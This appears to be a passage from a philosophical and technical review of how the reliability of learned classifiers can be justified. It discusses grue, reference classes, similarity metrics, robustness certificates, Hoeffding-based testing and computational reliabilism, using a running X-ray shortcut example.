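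A good test result also counts against the no-free-lunch average. If coin tosses had settled the diagnosis for every scan, a rule chosen beforehand would have had less than a one in 10¹⁵⁰ chance of getting at least 900 of 1,000 held-out scans right. Someone who thought a more orderly world even remotely possible would now be almost certain of it. However, the result is no evidence against a world with a grue-like order, where the pattern holds at the tested hospitals and reverses elsewhere. Grue is therefore a stronger argument for scepticism about tested systems than the no-free-lunch average is.

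Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think the theorems misdescribe how people use learning procedures. The theorems assume that a learner receives only data, but many standard procedures also require a model, a set of candidate rules that somebody specifies. One can reasonably expect such a procedure only to do as well as possible relative to the model, and learning theory offers guarantees of that kind. These guarantees explain why choosing the rule with the fewest training errors is better than choosing the one with the most, and why cross-validation is better than its opposite.

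Suppose the model in the oatmeal example is that at most one feature determines the taste. That leaves eight rules: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each of the three features (tasty if hot, tasty if cold, and so on). Only "tasty if hot" fits all six bowls, so the learner predicts that the two hot, bright bowls are tasty. With this model, the learner can identify temperature as the relevant feature from the data, without being told in advance.

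The sceptical argument establishes only that a learner needs some assumption. That assumption need not be a list of relevant features and can be much more general, such as "few features matter". It can also be false. The rule "tasty if hot and dull" fits the same six bowls, and if that rule is correct, the learner gets both remaining bowls wrong.

Statistical learning theory does not guarantee that the assumed model, meaning the set of candidate rules, is a good one. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) points out that for any such set there are situations in which every rule in the set does badly, so no model, however simple, has an absolute justification. The developer who preferred the marker rule to the opacity rule chose correctly, but only relative to a model containing both rules and to the training hospitals.

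Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who deny that induction needs a general principle that the world is suited to learning. On this local view, each inference rests on its own particular assumption. For the X-ray classifier, one such assumption would be that no scanner prints a mark that correlates with the diagnosis. A developer can investigate this by asking the radiographers, but only if the developer has thought of scanners as a possible problem. This doesn't refute Hume, since trusting the radiographers takes another induction, but it does turn a general doubt into a question that someone can check.

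### Deep networks and the reference class problem

Statisticians have long faced a version of this difficulty, called the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, gives the example of William Smith, who wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He is a 40-year-old American man and a heavy smoker, and the survival rates of those two groups differ. The statistics alone do not determine which group's rate he should use.

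The problem has mattered in court. In December 1991 officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi carrying 427.7 grams of heroin, and the court needed to estimate the total he had carried on this and seven earlier trips. It first multiplied the known amount by eight, which in effect used a class with one member, but that judgment did not stand. The next estimate used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport during the period of his trips. Critics asked why the class should not have been all smugglers, or toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one.

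The usual advice is to choose the narrowest class that still has reliable statistics, and to define it only by features that affect the prediction. Buchholz explains that these aims conflict in classical statistics because each extra feature narrows the class to fewer cases, which a model can more easily memorise.

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can escape this conflict when there are very many features and very many examples. Some networks in these settings fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases accurately. In effect, they place each individual in an extremely narrow class without losing reliability, and nobody has to select the features by hand. If this is right, it is the most direct challenge to the idea that somebody must first say which features matter.

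The argument works only for new cases from the same distribution as the training data, a condition Buchholz also uses to link training to prediction. The argument counts a feature as relevant if knowing it changes the prediction, which makes the printed marker highly relevant. Among patients with opacity at the training hospitals, 99 percent of those with the marker have pneumonia, against 32 percent of those without it (again assuming that the two features' errors are independent). At other hospitals, the figure is 90 percent with or without the marker. A network that uses both features has therefore found the right class for patients at the training hospitals, but someone still has to decide whether the next patient belongs with them, which is also a reference class problem.

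### Doing as well as the best available method

Spelda and Stritecky conclude that any justification for a claim of future reliability would be circular. They propose aiming for optimality instead, which means doing as well as the best available method. They take this idea from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose approach, called meta-induction, applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events.

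It works in rounds. In each round, *m* methods make a prediction, the outcome becomes known, and each method earns a score between 0 and 1. The meta-inductive forecaster predicts a weighted average of their predictions, in which a method's weight grows exponentially with its total score so far. After *n* rounds, the forecaster's average score falls short of the best method's by at most

1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*)

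With 10 methods, the bound is about 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.009 after 100,000. The proof requires the penalty for error to be a convex function of the prediction, but it requires no assumption about the world, so the bound holds even if conditions change in every round. Schurz avoids the circle because the bound is a theorem. Inductive methods have the best record so far, so the theorem justifies preferring them at present.

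The theorem sets no fixed minimum for reliability, because its guarantee depends on how well the best of the ten methods performs. If the best method averages 0.90, the forecaster averages at least 0.815, but if the best averages only 0.55, the guarantee falls to 0.465.

The X-ray rules show a further limit. Suppose a forecaster combines the marker rule and the opacity rule, and after 1,000 scans at the training hospitals the marker rule has been right 950 times and the opacity rule 900 times. Under Spelda and Stritecky's weighting, the marker rule counts about 41 times as much as the opacity rule, so at a new hospital the forecaster starts by following the marker almost entirely. The opacity rule does much better there, but its total of correct readings takes about 125 more scans to catch up. Many patients receive a poor reading before then, and the forecaster corrects itself only if someone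 supplies a confirmed diagnosis after each scan.

Spelda and Stritecky recommend keeping public records of how learned systems perform, and note that this works better when fewer results stay private. Such records would help a hospital choose between systems that other hospitals have used for years. They would help much less with a new system, or with an old one in a setting where nobody has yet checked its answers.

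## The view that reliability should be judged over similar inputs

On the similarity view, a system's reliability on an input depends on how often it is right on similar inputs. Suppose a hospital wants to use a new system, with no track record, to read a patient's scan. On this view, if the system is right on a high share of similar scans, a doctor can reasonably trust its answer, even if it fails badly on other inputs. This requires a similarity metric, a rule that gives a distance between any two inputs, instead of a list of relevant features.

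### Why the range has to be local

The most developed argument for the view comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman's 1979 work, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose someone who cannot see a picture believes it contains a dog because an image classifier labelled it a dog picture. Checking whether this process is reliable requires counting right and wrong answers over some range of inputs, most obviously every input the system could receive.

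Almost no learned system would count as reliable by this standard. Most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, and a classifier usually has no way to answer "none of these", so it names an object. Tiny changes to an ordinary picture can also produce absurd answers, such as "ostrich" for a yellow bus. Counting only realistic photographs does not solve the problem. Alcorn and colleagues found that classifiers fail on familiar vehicles in odd poses. Another classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a banana. Systems also fail when circumstances change. Software that forecast demand for products worked well until the pandemic changed what people bought, and fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious wrongly flagged many honest customers.

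So a reliabilist must either accept that nobody ever gains a justified belief from such a system or judge its reliability over a smaller range of inputs. The first option is hard to accept because, for example, a simple model can predict house prices better than people do, as long as the houses are of the kinds in its training data.

One objection is that the range can stay global if we describe the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the classifier about daytime photographs of dogs". But a user who sees only the output goes through the same mental steps whatever the input was, so nothing in the user's thinking distinguishes the narrower process. And if we could divide a process by every factor that affects accuracy, any process would count as perfectly reliable on the occasions when it happens to work. For example, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right,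 so their method would be perfectly reliable if we narrowed it to that case.

Judging reliability over "normal circumstances" has problems too. If the training data define what is normal, anything their collectors overlooked counts as abnormal, however common it is. If the designers' intentions define it, a system's reliability depends on how ambitious its designers were. The language model GPT-3 could do tasks that its makers had probably not planned for, and it would be odd if that alone made its answers on those tasks untrustworthy.

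### Two limits on the range

The similarity view limits the range of cases used to judge reliability by output and by input. To judge the answer "there is a hammer in this picture", one counts the cases in which the system answers "hammer" and those in which it should have but didn't. The limit by output matters because accuracy varies between labels. Image classifiers, for example, have done well on teapots and hammers and badly on screens and printers. Within those cases, one counts only inputs close to the actual one. No formula gives the size of the range, but it has to be large enough to rule out flukes like 2 × 2 and small enough to leave out conditions that have little to do with the case at hand.

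In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that classifies faces as male or female. It was right about 99 percent of the time for white men and 65.3 percent of the time for the group on which it did worst, where guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. On the similarity view, a user has good reason to trust the answer for a white man's face, because the system is right on nearly all similar faces, and much less reason to trust it for a face from the other group. That seems correct, and it is an advantage over reporting a single accuracy for everyone, which would describe neither group.

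The example is easier than most, though, because people already had reasons to think that sex and skin colour mattered. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by these features to get their figures. Sorting them by lighting or camera angle might have produced groups with quite different scores, and each face would have belonged to one of those groups as well.

### How the choice of distance changes the result

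Defenders of the view cite a distance that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 for explaining automated decisions. For two inputs *x* and *x*′ described by several variables, it is

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the variables *k*. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures the typical spread of a variable. It is the median of the distances between each person's value and the median value. Dividing by it stops a variable with large numbers, such as income, from outweighing one with small numbers, such as age.

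Suppose the X-ray data record age, an opacity score from 0 to 10, and whether the scanner printed a marker, and that the three divisors are 10, 2 and 0.5. There are three patients:

| Patient | Age | Opacity score | Marker | Distance from A, marker counted | Distance from A, marker left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| B | 62 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 + 0 + 2 = 2.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 60 | 8 | 0 | 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

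C is more similar to A than B is if the marker is counted, but B is much more similar to A if it is left out. The formula puts the variables on a common scale, but someone has to choose the variables first. The scaling is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The marker's divisor is 0.5 only because exactly half the scans carry the marker. If 49 percent did, its median absolute deviation would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero.

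The choice of which features count toward similarity can decide whether a system counts as reliable. At the new hospital from the first section, the marker has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Suppose that a score above 7 counts as opacity and that distance from patient A is measured without the marker. Nobody within a distance of 1 has opacity, so about 90 in every 100 of these patients are healthy, and half carry the marker. If the distance includes the marker, the 50 who carry it are at least 2 away from A and are no longer in range.

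The marker rule gives "healthy" for A. Applying the output limit, we count the patients for whom the rule gives "healthy" and those who really are healthy. The table does this for A and B, and for the opacity rule as well:

| Rule and patient | Correct, marker counted | Correct, marker left out |
|---|---|---|
| Marker rule, A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 95 (47%) |
| Marker rule, B | 5 of 50 (10%) | 5 of 55 (9%) |
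| Opacity rule, A or B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Both metrics show that the marker rule is useless for patient B. For patient A, one metric gives 90 percent and the other 47. When the marker is counted, the shortcut looks exactly as reliable as the sensible rule, because both call everyone in the range healthy. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they differ because the metrics weight the marker differently, as Goodman and Watanabe would have predicted. Giving the marker a weight of zero amounts to judging it irrelevant.

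### Plausible changes and accidental success

The similarity view has two further conditions that might determine the weights without such a judgment. Changes to the input must be plausible, and the system's success must not be accidental.

A face with a slightly different nose is a plausible variant of a real face, while one with a third eye is not. If "plausible" means "reasonably likely where the system will be used", the condition needs no list of relevant features. At the new hospital, a scan like A's with a marker added is plausible, since half the scans there have one. The range should therefore include such scans, and the marker rule then scores 47 percent. But a developer who knew only the training hospitals would think such scans unusual, because only 14 percent of the patients without opacity at those hospitals carry a marker. The condition therefore works if someone knows the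 conditions of use well enough, which is a demanding requirement but a different one from knowing which features matter.

One less reassuring example used to defend the view is that some young birds recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. The argument is that to judge how reliable this is, we should vary the shape of the beak and the lighting but not the colour of the spot, partly because the bird relies on the colour. By the same reasoning, we should hold the marker fixed when judging the marker rule, and every shortcut would then count as reliable. The other reason given is that a green spot is not a plausible variation. This is a better reason, but it doesn't apply to markers, which can plausibly vary.

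The condition that success must not be accidental comes from a thought experiment. In a region full of fake barns, all the yellow buildings happen to be real barns. Fortuna, who has seen only one barn in her life, a yellow one, calls every yellow building a barn. In that region she is always right, but only by luck. On this view, whether a learned system's success is accidental depends on its training. The face classifier's success with white men is not accidental, because it learned mostly from their faces.

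The marker rule, however, also owes its success to training. The developer chose it for its test score, so on this reading it is non-accidentally reliable at the training hospitals. One could reply that its success is still lucky, because a mark from a scanner has nothing to do with lungs. That reply is sensible, but it relies on a judgment about which features are relevant. Defenders of the view leave a full account of non-accidental reliability to future work, so someone may find a better one, but it is hard to see how any account could exclude the marker rule without depending on why the marker predicts the disease.

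### Hornischer's no-go result

Suppose everyone agreed on the metric. There would still be a problem with requiring a system's answer to hold for every similar input, as Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Two inputs are similar if the distance between them is less than some fixed number ε.
- A trustworthy behaviour, such as answering "pneumonia", is robust: if the system shows it on one input, it also shows it on every similar input.
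- The realistic inputs are path-connected, meaning that one can change any of them gradually into any other and pass only through realistic inputs on the way.

It follows that a trustworthy behaviour is trivial. The system shows it either on every realistic input or on none.

To prove this, suppose a system shows a trustworthy behaviour on input *s* but not on input *s*′. Because the inputs are connected, a chain of inputs leads from *s* to *s*′ in steps shorter than ε. The system shows the behaviour on *s*, so by robustness it also shows it on the next input in the chain, which is similar to *s*. Repeating this step along the chain shows that the system has the behaviour on *s*′, which contradicts the assumption.

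Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia when a patient's opacity score is above 7, and we require that its answer stay the same whenever the score changes by less than 0.5. A patient with a score of 10 is diagnosed with pneumonia, so patients with scores of 9.6, 9.2 and 8.8 must be too. After 25 steps of 0.4, so must a patient with clear lungs and a score of 0. Any useful classifier must therefore violate the requirement somewhere along the chain, as this one does at 7.

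The argument works for any metric under which such chains exist, so choosing better features does not avoid it. It fails if the realistic inputs fall into separate clusters more than ε apart. A system may then treat each cluster differently, which is enough for tasks with cleanly separated classes. But illness often develops gradually, and Hornischer argues that many tasks have no clean separation.

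The paper's main theorem uses neither a metric nor connected inputs. It assumes four principles:

- A system that shows a behaviour robustly does show it.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the more complex behaviour of either showing it or being safe from small changes that would trigger it.

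Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they imply that if a system shows a trustworthy behaviour on at least one input similar to a given input, it shows that behaviour on all such inputs.

Hornischer considers two weaker definitions of robustness. The non-uniform one lets ε vary, so that each input only needs some distance, however small, within which the behaviour persists. This allows the threshold at 7, because a score of 7.001 can have a range of 0.001. Another advantage is that all the usual pixel distances give the same verdicts. However, the definition violates the third principle, since on the boundary itself the behaviour is absent but never robustly absent. A larger problem is that the definition rules out almost nothing. A typical network computes a continuous function, so if it answers "stop sign" whenever its score exceeds 0.9, that answer counts as robust however badly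 the network has learned. Even a range smaller than a computer's rounding error would satisfy the definition, although it would offer no protection in practice.

The probabilistic definition requires only that the behaviour be likely among similar inputs. Each input has its own probability distribution, in which closer inputs are more likely, and the behaviour counts as robust if its probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.7. Suppose each opacity score's distribution is a bell curve centred on that score, with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 7.6 then counts as robustly "pneumonia", but a score of 7.1 does not, since only 54 percent of its curve lies above 7. This definition gives up the first principle, because a behaviour can be likely among similar inputs but absent on the input itself. It must also give up another principle to avoid triviality, which in Hornischer's example is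 again the third. Hornischer regards the definition as a promising middle course that needs more work.

This definition is also the closest to the similarity view, which requires a high share of right answers on nearby inputs, not all of them. The no-go result therefore rules out a stricter version of the view but does not refute the view itself. A developer could require only that no small change turns "pneumonia" directly into "healthy", and have the system answer "unsure" in a band at least ε wide between the two. A small change could still turn a diagnosis at the edge of the band into "unsure", but not into the opposite diagnosis.

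### What a robustness certificate covers

No useful classifier can be robust at every input, but engineers can prove that one is robust at a particular input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classifier's answer. Testing with known attacks cannot establish such a distance, because someone may find a better attack.

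The cheapest method limits how fast a network's scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant *L* if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than *L* times that distance. If the winning class scores *F*₁ and the runner-up *F*₂, and we measure distance in the ordinary Euclidean way, the answer cannot change within a radius of

*r* = (*F*₁ − *F*₂) / (*L*√2)

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 and *L* = 1, the radius is about 0.49. Designers can guarantee that *L* is at most 1 by building the network from layers that never increase distances. Producing the certificate then takes no more computation than producing the answer.

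Until recently such networks were small and inaccurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with up to two billion parameters, and their results on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, were the best to date for this type of certificate:

| Pictures | Certified radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
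| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated training pictures | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with extra generated training pictures | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The ImageNet rows come from two models, one trained for each radius. At the larger radius, the previous best of this type certified 14.2 percent. Accuracy was still rising as the models grew, so these figures will probably improve. For now, the guarantee means a large loss of accuracy, since the ordinary classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained in 2020 averaged 75.9 percent.

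Randomized smoothing is an alternative that works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. *RRISE* (2026) gives the guaranteed radius as *r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where σ is the amount of noise, *p* is the probability of the winning answer and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method estimates *p* from samples. It can also need 100,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to more than 1,500 hours of processor time for ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

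Formal verification tools take a finished network and a written property, such as "no change below this size alters the answer", and search for a proof or a counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between seven such tools and still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem. For common types of network, a search guaranteed to settle the question can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. To reflect how much a false guarantee matters, the contest awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one.

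A valid proof about a network may not hold when the network runs, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and real computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes inputs on which rounding makes a formally verified tool's certificates false. Its remedy is to subtract a bound on the rounding error from the margin between the scores, which lowered certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10.

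The more important limits would remain even if the arithmetic were perfect. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about a scan, the certificate guarantees that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood.

The neighbourhood is also smaller than it sounds. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, contains 150,528 brightness values. Raising each by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 makes no visible difference, but it moves the picture a distance of about 1.5, beyond even the larger radius in the table. The classifier may well give the same answer, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

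Measuring similarity by pixel distance can favour shortcuts over real signs of disease. Suppose the printed marker is a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background. Adding it moves a greyscale scan a distance of √100 = 10. A rule that relies only on the marker can therefore have a certificate with a radius of 5, because its answer need not change until a scan has moved half that distance. Suppose also that an early sign of disease brightens 2,500 pixels by 2 percent of the full range, which moves the scan a distance of 0.02 × √2,500 = 1. A rule that distinguishes a scan with the sign from the same scan without it cannot give both a radius above 0.5. The largest possible radius is thus ten times greater for the shortcut than for the real sign, and a developer who selected models for large certificates would favour the shortcut.

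*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) argues that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. It alters one photograph of a rose hip in four ways. The largest change to any pixel is the same in all four, but they score differently on the paper's own measure of threat.

Text has no natural equivalent of a pixel distance, so people have to state explicitly which differences are relevant. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) certifies encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers. For each text, the user must declare a finite list of edits that preserve the meaning, such as swapping in a synonym, and a second finite list of edits that change it, such as adding "not" or altering a quantity. The certificate holds if every edit on the second list moves the encoder's output further than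 any edit on the first. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the listed edits and relies on people deciding beforehand which differences matter.

### Learning the metric from data

A defender of the similarity view can reply that people learn what counts as similar, so a machine could too. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Second-Order Induction*, give the example of judging a car's quality. A child may group cars by colour, but adults know that make is a better guide, because they have seen that cars of the same colour differ in quality and that the same car comes in many colours.

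Their model predicts the outcome of a new case by averaging the outcomes of past cases, each weighted by its similarity to the new one. To choose the similarity function, it predicts each past case from the others and averages the squared errors. The best function has the lowest sum of this average and a small penalty *c* for each variable it uses. In the simplest version, a function selects some yes-or-no variables and treats two cases as similar if they agree on all of them.

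Whether this settles the metric depends on the data. If the outcome is a fixed function of a limited number of variables, all of them informative, then with enough independent cases and a small penalty for each variable used, the method will almost certainly select exactly those variables, and people who share the data will agree. If the number of variables keeps growing while the number of cases stays fixed, it becomes almost certain that two sets with no variables in common will tie for best. Argenziano and Gilboa compare the first situation to car insurance and the second to predicting revolutions, where there are few cases and a great many ways to describe them. They also prove that finding the best set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Medical imaging looks more like predicting revolutions, with thousands of pixels and often only hundreds of patients, though neighbouring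 pixels are so closely related that the theorem's assumptions may not hold.

One of their examples has 12 past cases and two variables. Each variable alone gives an error of 0.2, and using both is worse because the groups of similar cases become too small. For a new case with the first property but not the second, the metric based on one variable gives a probability of 5/6 and the metric based on the other gives 1/6. Two metrics can also agree on every past case and still disagree on later ones. If the marker and the opacity always appeared together in the training scans, those scans could not show which one to use for judging similarity.

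In the original X-ray example, the marker agrees with the diagnosis more often than opacity does. With a great many scans from the training hospitals, the average squared error is 0.090 using opacity alone, 0.0475 using the marker alone and about 0.0355 using both. If the penalty for each variable is below 0.012, the learned metric uses both. If the penalty is higher, it uses only the marker, or neither variable if the penalty is high enough, but it never uses opacity alone. The method learns which differences predicted the answer in the data, so a spurious correlation becomes part of the metric.

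Metrics can also be based on human judgment. Researchers show people an original picture and two altered versions, ask which version is closer to the original, and fit a metric to the answers. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that distances based on the internal features of large image models agree with such judgments far better than pixel distances do. However, these metrics are themselves networks, and an attacker can fool them with small changes too. LipSim addresses this by using a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which gives the metric its own certificate, but that certificate still depends on pixel distance.

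Metrics fitted to human judgment work well for some tasks. What people see largely settles whether the label "dog" is correct, and such a metric will treat two pictures as alike when they differ only in compression or camera. A system that labels them differently can then be identified as unreliable, even if nobody suspected those cues. This is probably the strongest case for the similarity view, because it covers cues that no one has named. But it assumes that differences people do not notice are irrelevant. That assumption may be wrong for a disease with faint signs, and nobody could tell Goodman's glasses of water and acid apart by looking.

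Similarity can also be used to reject inputs that are too unlike the training data. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, train a network that compresses each input to a few numbers, reconstructs the input from them and predicts its label. Their SAGE score combines the compressed input's distance from the nearest compressed training examples, the reconstruction error, and the network's confidence in the predicted label. For each of these quantities, they measure what fraction of the training data is at least as unusual as the input.

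They tested the score as a filter for separate classifiers. On handwritten digits that they had blurred, flipped, stretched or otherwise altered, removing inputs with a SAGE score below 0.05 raised a classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, from 0.76 to 0.90. On altered CIFAR-10 pictures, a stricter threshold of 0.2 raised average precision, another measure of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.44 to 0.86. These gains are large, but most altered digits scored at or near zero, so the 0.90 applies only to the minority that passed the filter. The filter works well if a hospital can send the rejected cases to a person.

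Judging reliability over similar inputs misses what Schreyer and colleagues call imposters. For example, a 5 flipped upside down can look like an ordinary 2, so nothing marks it as unusual. The researchers removed such digits from their analysis and expect the problem to be rare in more complex pictures, because they saw none in CIFAR-10.

Shortcuts cause a similar problem even when nobody alters the images. At the training hospitals, 7 percent of scans show a marker and no opacity, and about two thirds of those patients have pneumonia. At the new hospital, 25 percent of scans show the same combination, but only 10 percent of those patients have pneumonia. A filter of this kind would accept these scans because each one closely resembles scans in the training data. Pneumonia is less common among patients with such scans at the new hospital, and no distance between scans can measure that difference.

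## The view that testing on representative data is enough

People who think testing on representative data is enough say a developer should draw cases at random from the setting where the system will be used, compare its answers with the correct ones, and report the share it gets right. They think it doesn't matter which features produced the answers, as long as the sample is large and represents the intended use. Counting right and wrong answers can also reveal a difference between hospitals that measuring the distance between scans misses.

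### What a random sample guarantees

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard inequality behind this view in 1963. Let *p* be a rule's accuracy in some setting. A developer who has already settled on the rule draws *n* cases independently from that setting, and the rule gets a share *p̂* of them right. For any margin *t*,

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2exp(−2*nt*²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 points, the bound is 2exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²) = 2exp(−8), or about 0.0007. The chance that the test score misses the true accuracy by 2 points or more is then below 0.1 percent. With 1,000 cases, the bound is 0.90 for a margin of 2 points, which is almost no guarantee, and 0.013 for a margin of 5 points.

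The formula contains only the number of cases and the margin. It does not include the size of the network, how it learned or the features it uses, because the test reduces every case to "right" or "wrong" and the inequality concerns averages of such results. Testers therefore do not have to list the relevant features.

This is an advantage in the X-ray example. Suppose the developer obtains 100 scans with confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital. The marker rule is right half the time there, and the opacity rule is right 90 percent of the time. For 100 cases and a margin of 20 points, the exponent is again 8, so the chances that the marker rule scores 70 or more and that the opacity rule scores 70 or less are each below 0.1 percent. A hundred scans are therefore enough to tell the two rules apart, even if nobody has noticed the marker. The same sample would also be enough to detect a grue-like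 rule that works at the training hospitals and reverses at this one.

As with any held-out test, the developer has to fix the rule before seeing the test cases. Someone who compares 100 rules, all fixed in advance, on the same 10,000 cases has to multiply the bound by 100, which gives 6.7 percent. Grote and colleagues add that the guarantee holds only before the draw, since an unlucky sample can still mislead. Testing for failures that are both rare and serious, as in driving, requires far more than 10,000 cases.

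A representative sample also estimates an average, which can hide a group that the system serves badly. In the first section's mixed test set, the marker rule scored higher as long as fewer than one scan in nine came from a hospital where the marker is uninformative. If the real mix of patients is like that, a representative test favours the marker rule, even though the rule is no better than chance at those hospitals. The developer could discover this by scoring each hospital separately. This requires knowing only which hospital each scan came from, rather than a list of features, but somebody still has to think of sorting the cases by hospital.

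### Computational reliabilism

Representative test data are often unavailable. A scientist who uses software to predict something nobody has yet measured, for example, has no correct answers to check the predictions against. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán proposes a broader kind of evidence that still does not require looking inside the system. This position, computational reliabilism, applies Goldman's reliabilism to software. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, where a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time.

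People establish that a system is reliable through what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, formal checks of the code, and a record of methods that have worked before. The second is scientific practice, which includes the expert knowledge that goes into the system and how well its outputs fit existing knowledge in the field. The third is social, and includes debate, replication and acceptance by the relevant community. Durán compares this to trust in a microscope, which depends on the laws of optics, the skill of the person using it, and a community able to judge what they report.

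An earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, applies the indicators to BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's search method had succeeded in similar projects, and it drew on established knowledge about genes, diseases and drugs. Other scientists then objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and the resulting debate helped settle how much evidence the field should require.

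Durán does not think that accuracy is enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the network had not just memorised the photographs to get its original score. Durán still denies that the network justifies any belief about who is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what is known about crime, and because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances.

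A defender of testing could fairly reply that these photographs were not a representative sample, since about two in five showed someone wanted or convicted. But a better sample would not remove the whole problem, because Hoeffding's bound concerns agreement with the labels. If "convicted" is a poor stand-in for what people want to know, a larger test will only measure agreement with that stand-in more precisely.

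Grote and colleagues object that two of the indicators, the track record and the trust of experts, presuppose that people already agree on how to use and judge such systems. Learned systems tend to disrupt that agreement. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume the kind of understanding it is supposed to supply. Grote and colleagues also point out that doctors combine a system's output with their own judgment, so a test of the system alone does not show whether their decisions improve. Showing that would ideally take a randomised trial.

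Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, sold well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgment. Durán also leaves open how to rank the indicators when they conflict.

For example, the marker rule could have careful code, a high test score, a long record of success and the confidence of the staff at the training hospitals. Its outputs would not look odd to a doctor either, because "this patient has pneumonia" is an ordinary diagnosis. The indicators would reveal a problem only if an expert asked what the diagnosis depended on, or if somebody tested the rule elsewhere.

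### Whether familiar data predict results on new data

Collecting labelled cases from every place where a model will be used is expensive, so developers would like to rely on its score on ordinary held-out data. This is reasonable if models that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, but researchers have disagreed since about 2020 about whether they do.

D'Amour and colleagues gave early evidence against it. Besides the 50 copies of a standard image classifier described in the first section, they trained 30 copies of a larger one that had first learned from about 300 million other pictures. They tested both on damaged versions of the usual test pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

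| Test | Standard classifier, 50 copies | Larger classifier, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Pictures with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Among copies of the same classifier, the usual score barely predicted which copy would do best on damaged pictures, with all the correlations weak enough to be consistent with zero. The correlations were somewhat higher for ObjectNet, at 0.22 for the standard classifier and 0.47 for the larger one. Two copies of the standard classifier gave different answers for about a quarter of the usual pictures of objects that ObjectNet covers, and for half of the ObjectNet pictures.

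The same team found this in other fields. They built 1,000 formulas that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Some groups of variants nearly always occur together, so a formula can use any one variant to represent its group. The choice hardly affected accuracy in the mostly British population that supplied the training data, but it affected accuracy much more in a "non-British" population. The rank correlation between the formulas' performance in the two populations was only 0.135. The team also trained 100 versions of a language model, BERT, to score how alike two sentences are. All did about equally well on the standard test, but the correlation between how strongly a version associated professions with women and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

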